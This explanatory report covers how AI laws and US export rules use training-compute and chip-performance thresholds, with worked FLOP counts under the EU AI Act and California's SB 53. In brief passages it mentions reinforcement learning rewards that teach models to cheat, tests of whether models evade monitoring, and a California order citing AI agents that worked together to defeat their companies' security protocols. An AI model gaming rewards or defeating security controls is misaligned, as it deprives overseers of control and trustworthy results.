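Hooker (2024) questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that fixed thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give thresholds, and that regulators can update the number. Their reply holds when a threshold is used as a first filter, but they also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which looks too optimistic. o1 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss, and a regulator who reviewed a threshold every few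 years would have missed that jump.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) similarly objected that governments were writing rules that assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 are evidence against such a wall, but they don't weaken the rest of the argument, because the training total still excludes inference compute.

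Erben, Negele and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. They suggest using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of tying a fixed amount of compute to a fixed level of capability. This approach still works when all developers adopt a new method, because the ranking doesn't change. It works less well when developers keep their methods secret. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and if so, a ranking by FLOP would place its models too low.

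Improving algorithmic efficiency is an even greater problem for agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, about 3,300 H100s could match that run two years later. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, or already are. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a developer using the latest methods would still need 10^26 to match it. If he is right, inspectors have more time, but the compute required has already fallen by two-thirds.

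Some critics object that two models trained with equal FLOP can differ greatly because they learned from different data. Pachocki explains, for example, that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. A small model trained on biological data could also be more dangerous in that field than a much larger chatbot. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models pose significant risks and want other rules to cover some of them. In practice, though, nobody has a simple measure of data quality. Regulators could count tokens, but a token count doesn't distinguish a chemistry textbook from spam, and the FLOP total already depends on the number of tokens.

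OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed measures other than training compute for deciding when development should slow down. OpenAI's Pachocki wants common limits based on loss and other measurements. Anthropic's Kaplan objects that developers could game a limit on loss. He adds that such a limit might push them towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would instead combine capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These would be better evidence of what a model can do, but the capability scores and evasion tests require a trained model, and the auditors need access that companies can refuse. Training compute is still easier to get before a run begins.

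## Checking a training run against a legal threshold

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. To check whether a law applies, a developer adds up the operations in a training run, usually before it starts, and compares the total with the law's threshold. Deciding which operations to count is the hard part, because the laws differ and some are vague. The hypothetical run worked through below totals 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP by the European Commission's method, but could total only 9.5 × 10^25 under California's law, which is below that law's threshold of 10^26.

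### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Training computation "measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25" | None | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| European Commission's guidelines on the Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | None | Indicative, not binding |
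| California SB 53 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
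| Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | None | A 2025 proposal |

The two 10^23 figures are unrelated. The European one helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", which brings basic duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The American one applied to biological models, and was set at a thousandth of the general American threshold because a fairly small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen.

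Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's. Such frameworks can still define a covered model differently, so a developer should compare the definitions before applying one state's result in another.

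In California, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

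The European threshold has no revenue test, so a company with no income has the same duties as Google once it trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Some of the earlier estimates are precise enough to compare with these limits:

| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | EU limit, 10^25 | California limit, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
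| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-4 | 9 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^26 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok 3 | 1.1 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 | Above | Probably above |

The table compares only sizes and doesn't show whether a law applies to these models, some of which came out before the laws took effect. The estimates also leave out private synthetic data, which outsiders can rarely see, so DeepSeek-V3's legal total could be higher than its pre-training count.

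### Counting under the European guidelines

The European Commission published its counting rules in July 2025, in the guidelines that contain the faulty footnote on long contexts. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so in practice a developer needs a good reason to count differently.

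A developer should first check which limit it is measuring against, because the Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, and so for most uses of the 10^23 figure, the term covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 limit, it means the cumulative total, which also includes the operations used to generate private synthetic data. A developer who used the narrower count for the higher limit could miss a large part of the total.

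The 10^23 FLOP threshold is meant to match a model with about a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. The European Commission supports it with eight unnamed models, whose training used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold isn't conclusive. A model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a versatile model below the threshold may be.

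A developer has to estimate whether a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP limit before the main pre-training run starts. The AI Act's drafters reasoned that companies can do this because they plan and reserve their chips well in advance. The Commission treats everything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, as part of that model's lifecycle, so developers below the limit have to keep a running total. If a model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release and the developer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning months later, the model crosses the limit while customers are already using it.

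The general rule is to include all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Training teacher models for distillation |
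| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

Similar cases can fall into different categories. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count, because the developer needed the other 90 to choose the ten. If the experiment fails and the developer throws away all 100, none of those operations count. A careful log therefore has to record what happened to each batch of data as well as how many operations it took.

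The treatment of inherited compute is stranger, because it depends on how a new model benefits from an older one's training. A developer who starts from the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train must add that amount to the new model's total. A developer who uses the same model as a teacher, training a new model to imitate it, can leave out the whole amount.

The exception for public data could also be abused. It exists because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text there. Read literally, though, it would let a developer lower its compute total by publishing a dataset it had generated privately. The Commission might refuse to accept that, since its list of exceptions is only a set of examples and may change.

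The exception for reward models covers training them but doesn't mention the operations they use to score answers while the main model learns. Those operations contribute to the main model's capabilities, so the general rule suggests including them. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, scoring with a reward model as large as the main model increased the total by more than half, which is too much to ignore.

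The developer can estimate the total computation from the model's design or from the chips and their running time, as long as, in its best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the estimate it reports. It has to document its assumptions. The margin is tight, since outsiders who apply both methods to the same run often get estimates that differ by more than 30%. A developer should do better if it kept logs of the run.

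If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer reports the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes the method. In the same notification, it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark scores. The duties still apply while the Commission considers this. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

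Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The Commission can change the 10^25 limit through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can revise the guidelines whenever it needs to. On 1 May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version with no amendments. A developer should check that page again before relying on the exceptions, because the list of exceptions is the part most likely to change.

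### A run near California's limit

Suppose a company has already trained a large model and uses it to write training data for a new one. The company keeps this data private, trains the new model on it and on ordinary text, and then improves the new model with reinforcement learning.

| Item | FLOP | EU method | California, without synthetic data | California, with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
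| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Writing private synthetic data | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 0 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher model | 2 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.25 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The model used 12.5 times the European limit, so the finer details don't change the result there. In California, it is either 5% below the limit or 25% above it, depending on those details.

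The definitions in California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* don't settle whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold. They require a developer to include "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but they don't mention synthetic data. One reading is that the list is complete, and that generating data is a separate activity that comes before the training run. The other is that "shall include" introduces a minimum, and that a model trained on the data was trained "using" the compute that produced it. The first reading fits the words better, in part because the EU's legislators had already named synthetic data and California's chose not to copy them. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it seems unlikely that a court has settled the point.

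A company in this position would be unwise to rely on the 5%, because leaving out attention or running a slightly longer reinforcement learning stage would be enough to cause an error of that size. California's definition has no equivalent of the 30% margin, and it covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

The company in this example already became a frontier developer when it trained its teacher model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations. The synthetic data affects only whether the new model is also a frontier model and needs its own transparency report.

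The answer would matter more if another company had trained the teacher, because the developer's status would then depend entirely on the new model, and therefore on the 3 × 10^25 operations for the synthetic data. If the developer rented the teacher over the internet, this figure would be uncertain too, because the developer would have to estimate it from the number of tokens it bought and a guess at the teacher's size.

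An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that California may need to count the teacher's training compute as well. Otherwise, a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a small model with similar abilities and release only the small one, which would fall outside the law. Counting the teacher would raise the total in the example to 3.25 × 10^26, or 2.95 × 10^26 without synthetic data.

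Two things narrow the loophole. A company that trains a teacher above 10^26 is already a frontier developer, however its student's computing power is counted. California's definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person" used, so counting another company's teacher probably wouldn't bring a small developer under the law. The rule would make the most difference when one company trains both models and each is below the limit. If the teacher and student each took 6 × 10^25 operations, neither would be a frontier model under the present definition, but their total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

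Counting the teacher's operations would also be hard to enforce. Lawfare acknowledges that tracing is difficult when the teacher is an open model that anyone can download. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, so nobody would have had to add the teacher's operations to the student's. The legislature later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so that wording may no longer be in force.

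### The same run at a tenth of the size

If every number in the example is ten times smaller, the European limit becomes the hard one to check. Pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, synthetic data 3 × 10^24 and reinforcement learning 1.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25% over the European limit and far below California's.

With a 30% margin, the true total could be between 8.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25. Part of that range is below the limit, but the developer still has to notify the Commission because the duty depends on the estimate. The margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and doesn't raise the limit to 1.3 × 10^25.

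The margin does create a range in which two honest developers could reach different answers:

| True total, FLOP | Can an acceptable estimate fall below 10^25? | Can an acceptable estimate fall above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

In the example, if the true total is 1.25 × 10^25, an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 is within this margin, and a developer who made it in good faith wouldn't have to notify straight away. The developer couldn't simply choose the low figure, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement. The developer also has to keep comparing the plan with its actual use of compute. By the end of the run, the logs should show that the total is over the limit, and the two-week notification period would start then at the latest.

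Small accounting decisions can also move this run across the limit. If the company used one sample in ten and counted only the operations for those samples, synthetic data would add 3 × 10^23 instead of 3 × 10^24, and the total would be 9.8 × 10^24. Leaving out the other nine would break the rule on discarded samples. If all the synthetic data were already public, the company could properly leave it out, and the total would be 9.5 × 10^24.

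The teacher in this version took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is over the European limit by itself. If the company sells access to the teacher in the EU, it must notify the Commission about that model regardless of the student. The answer is less clear if the company uses the teacher only internally. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Writing the training data for a commercial model could well qualify.

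### Equal counting and unequal precision

The Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. This makes a design-based count simple, because the same model trained on the same tokens has the same total at any precision. But it treats companies differently even when they spend the same amount of money.

Suppose two companies each use 50 million H100-hours. At the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed, each run costs $100 million. One company trains with 16-bit numbers and the other with 8-bit numbers, and each reaches 40% of the chip's peak speed for that format.

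| | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 396 | 792 |
| Total, FLOP | 7.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Above 10^26? | No | Yes |

The 8-bit company can spend its extra operations on a larger model or more data, although rounding offsets some of the gain.

Real 8-bit runs may not be twice as fast as 16-bit runs. To pass 10^26 operations with these GPU-hours, the 8-bit company would need 28% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 reached 17%, and at that rate the company's run would total 6.2 × 10^25 operations, below the limit. Nvidia reached 44% in a short benchmark, which would put the run well above the limit. The gap between low-precision and 16-bit runs could grow with newer chips, because a GB300's 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak.

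A law could remove the difference by weighting each operation by its number of bits, as the American export-control score for chips does. The two runs in the table would then have equal totals. But developers would have to record how many operations they performed at each precision, and outsiders would find the total almost impossible to check. Counting all operations equally is probably better for a rule meant only to identify the largest runs, though it can distort comparisons between runs near the limit.

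California's law counts "integer or floating-point" operations, while Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Some chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, do their 8-bit arithmetic on integers. If a developer managed to do most of a training run in 8-bit integers, those operations would count in California but not under the literal wording of the European Act. The Commission's instruction to ignore precision doesn't resolve this, because it too refers to floating-point numbers. The American wording is therefore safer, though the issue is mostly theoretical for now, since developers generally train with floating-point numbers and use integers, if at all, to run finished models.

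### Should the limit be 10^25 or 10^26?

In October 2026, a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in the US Congress. It would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Anthropic wants this threshold, a tenth of California's, for large developers.

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, publicly objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that the limit was about a hundredth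 of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. He argued that large laboratories would gain an advantage because they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

The cost of reaching each limit gives some idea of who would be affected. These figures assume H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak and $2 per hour:

| Training compute, FLOP | H100-hours | Cost of the chips' time |
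|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 operations covers far more than the biggest laboratories. A well-funded start-up can find $14 million for a training run of that size, and efficient 8-bit training would reduce the cost further. As chips improve, more companies will be able to afford such a run, so a fixed threshold will cover more of them each year.

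Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is much weaker. It may be true of some companies' largest models, but few developers publish their totals, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said four days later that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. If he is right, several of the year's leading models used less than ten times Anthropic's proposed limit, and a limit of 10^26 would not cover them. Neither McCandlish's claim nor Sacks's figure has been verified.

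McCandlish's statement also shows that California's present limit could miss many of the advanced models the law is meant to cover. Their developer would still be covered if any one of its models were large enough. The problem gets worse as algorithms improve. If training efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^25 would keep covering models of today's capability for about two years longer than a limit of 10^26 would.

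The same trend supports Sacks's worry about scope. In two years, a model just above 10^25 might be as capable as today's leading models but well behind the leaders by then. Whether it should still be regulated depends on what the law is for. If the aim is to prevent particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, being overtaken by other models doesn't make it any safer. If the aim is to study new and poorly understood abilities, the law can concentrate on the newest models. The California Legislature anticipated the first problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

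Much of the disagreement could be settled without changing the threshold number of operations. If the federal bill had a revenue test as high as California's, a start-up with $50 million in sales could train a model of any size without taking on the duties of a large developer. Sacks's argument about small companies would then apply mainly to indirect effects, such as large customers demanding the same paperwork from everyone. But the test would also exempt a company with little revenue and a dangerous model.

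The European Act, by contrast, lets a developer argue that a model above the limit isn't among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far the model's total exceeds 10^25 operations, among other evidence. If the leading models use 10^27, a developer at 1.25 × 10^25 would have a good case. This is fairer than a fixed limit, but it requires officials who can judge the evidence, and the developer has to comply in the meantime.

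In August 2026, before the dispute over the bill, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argued that the legal definition should change as the technology does, and warned that a broad definition would burden relatively harmless models. A changing definition is sensible in principle, but someone needs the authority to change it, and developers need enough notice to know whether a planned run will be covered.

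### California's review of its definition

California has a weak procedure for this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the Legislature can ignore the recommendation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition directly. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly review and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

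The Department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does better on all three than most alternatives. Counting synthetic data would make verification harder. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a training run's compute from a company's chips, but they can seldom see how much text its other models wrote or how much of that text the company discarded. The current rule doesn't say whether synthetic data counts, and a clear rule either way would be an improvement.

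The Department must also take account of similar thresholds elsewhere, and align its recommendation with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as the purposes of California's Act allow. If Congress adopted 10^25, the Department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure.

The formal consultation closed on 1 June 2026, months before Sacks's objections and McCandlish's statement. The Department can still use later evidence, because the law requires it to assess recent developments. In early August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official list of these reports, showed none as filed.

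A separate set of proposals could make the definition less important. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), partly in response to a series of AI security incidents. The order refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their companies' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The recommendations aren't binding and need the Legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

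Sources differ on which companies the standards would cover. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes standards that "all AI companies must follow", whereas UA.News says they are for major developers of advanced models. If the governor's office is right, AI companies would have some duties however small their training runs, and a compute threshold would only determine which extra duties applied.

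One of the recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Very little of that computing would appear in a training total, because it consists largely of AI systems writing code and running experiments. The Commission lets developers leave exploratory research out of their count. A company could therefore stay below every training limit while using most of its chips to automate its own research, and a regulator would need the disclosed figure to find out.

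## Applying legal limits on chips and data centres

US export rules limit AI hardware by its speed, not by the size of a training run. The main measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The result can depend on which version of a product someone looks up. Three racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips are 3% below the limit that took effect in November 2026 by one specification and 8% above it by another.

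### Total Processing Performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules, uses this formula:

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bit length

Chip makers already count a multiply-add as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillion FLOP/s times the bit length. For an H100:

16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824

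8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding. If someone reports an H100's TPP as about 31,700, they have probably used the sparse rating, which the definition excludes, or doubled a datasheet speed that already includes the factor of two.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length cancels the speed it gains from shorter numbers, so a maker can't raise or lower the chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different precision. The EU counts training operations equally, without correcting for precision.

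The gain doesn't cancel exactly when halving the bit length changes a chip's speed by more or less than a factor of two. BIS uses the highest score at any precision:

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | None | 15,832 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Trainium3 | 10,736 | 20,136 | 10,068 | 20,136 |

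A GB300 has a 50% higher TPP than a GB200 because Nvidia made it three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. A customer who trains only with 8-bit numbers gets no benefit from this, but the chip still counts for more towards any TPP limit.

### Earlier measures

From the early 1990s until 2006, US export rules used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP also adjusted for bit length, but less strongly, multiplying each speed by 1/3 + bits/96. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 16-bit one as half and an 8-bit one as five-twelfths. With that adjustment, an H100 would score 67% higher at 8 bits than at 16.

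CTP limits became obsolete because ordinary computers kept exceeding them. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under export restrictions. The government repeatedly raised the limit for sales to countries such as China, from 2,000 MTOPS for some buyers in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Buyers could also connect many ordinary computers into one fast system, which a limit on each machine did little to prevent.

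In 2006, BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, three times the weight of other processors. The measure suited the scientific simulations that worried governments at the time, such as those for nuclear weapons.

AI made APP a poor guide, because APP measures 64-bit arithmetic and neural networks work well with much shorter numbers. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the newer B300 can do about 1.3 trillion, because Nvidia gave up most of that capacity to make room for low-precision arithmetic. On a 64-bit measure, the B300 would therefore score about a fiftieth of what an H100 does, although it is 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

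### The A800 and H800

In October 2022, BIS introduced limits on AI chips based on a score, calculated as speed multiplied by bit length. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

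Nvidia then made the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed for AI arithmetic. They were legal to sell to China because the rule restricted only chips that exceeded the limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how little the H800's slower links could slow a developer down. Each of its H800s performed about as many useful operations per second as each of Meta's H100s did for Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is imperfect because Meta used up to eight times as many chips and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits. But DeepSeek clearly kept the slower links from dominating its running time, partly by designing its software around them.

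The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that the new rule dropped the condition on link speed, and Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that a condition on performance density replaced it.

### Performance density and the H20

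Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. The area includes only logic circuits made with the more advanced transistors that the industry adopted at about 16 nanometres, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

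The density measure is meant to stop makers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But its density would still be 19.4, so the 2023 rule would cover it, because the rule also applied to data centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A second tier of limits applied to weaker chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the TPP threshold in the first pair and the density threshold in the second.

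| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Tokens per second for one user, 70-billion-parameter model | 48 | 57 |
| Highest tokens per second that arithmetic allows | 14,100 | 2,100 |

The last two rows repeat the earlier calculation for a dense model with one byte per parameter. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it can generate text for a single user 19% faster because its memory is faster. The H100 is far better for training and for processing long prompts.

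The 2022 rule applied only to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links, so it did not cover the A800 and H800, whose links were slower. The 2023 rule did not cover the H20 because it set no limit on memory. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that requirement did refer to memory and link bandwidth.

### The January 2026 rule

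On 15 January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200, but set limits on both arithmetic and memory. According to the official text in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers an application to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if:

- its TPP is less than 21,000, and
- its "total DRAM bandwidth" is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the usual kind of separate memory chip. Applications for faster chips face a presumption of denial, as do applications to ship even the slower ones to China from a third country. A chip that passes both tests still needs a licence, which BIS can refuse.

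| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 4,900 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,912 | 7,400 | No |

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that limit to fit the chip.

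The definition of DRAM bandwidth covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, and any connection to DRAM that an exporter doesn't count as part of the chip's link speed. It doesn't cover memory built into the processor itself, which Cerebras uses. Cerebras's processors are so large that they would exceed the TPP limit anyway, but a small chip with the same kind of memory could generate text very quickly and still pass both tests.

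Exporters must also report each chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power, though the rule sets no limit on these. An independent American laboratory has to confirm the specifications before each shipment, and can test a sample instead of every chip. TPP is a theoretical maximum, so an ordinary speed test wouldn't be enough. A chip that scored 15,000 in a test could still have a TPP above 21,000. The laboratory would also have to check the number of working circuits and their highest clock speed.

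For each product, the total TPP that an exporter ships to China and Macau also can't exceed 50% of the total it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. Because the limit compares shipments of the same product, counting TPP gives the same result as counting chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

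None of these limits clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. BIS released an interim final rule to address this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it as document 2026-23529.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines this as the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips in a group. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

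For H100s, the division is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s are within the limit and 758 exceed it, which matches ChinaTalk's "roughly equivalent to 760 H100s". A GB300 has a TPP of 60,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

The licence requirement starts above 12 million, so 200 GB300s are within the limit and 201 exceed it.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives 223 as the number of B300s that would exceed the limit, because it uses a TPP of 54,000. That is correct for B300s in ordinary eight-chip servers, which Nvidia rates at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. In its 72-chip GB300 racks, Nvidia rates each chip at 15,000 trillion. The article seems to have applied the server figure to the racks:

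| Three GB300 racks (216 chips) | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the server rating | 54,000 | 11.7 million | No |
| Using the rack rating | 60,000 | 13.0 million | Yes |

A supplier who relied on the article could therefore ship a third rack without realising it needed a licence. The safe method is to use the exact product's specification and count every chip in the rack.

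The limit is low compared with previous US thresholds. Based on the power figures given earlier, 757 H100s need about 1.5 megawatts of facility power and 200 GB300s about 0.6, while BIS's guidance in May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let each recipient import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the same rule's default allocation for most countries as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

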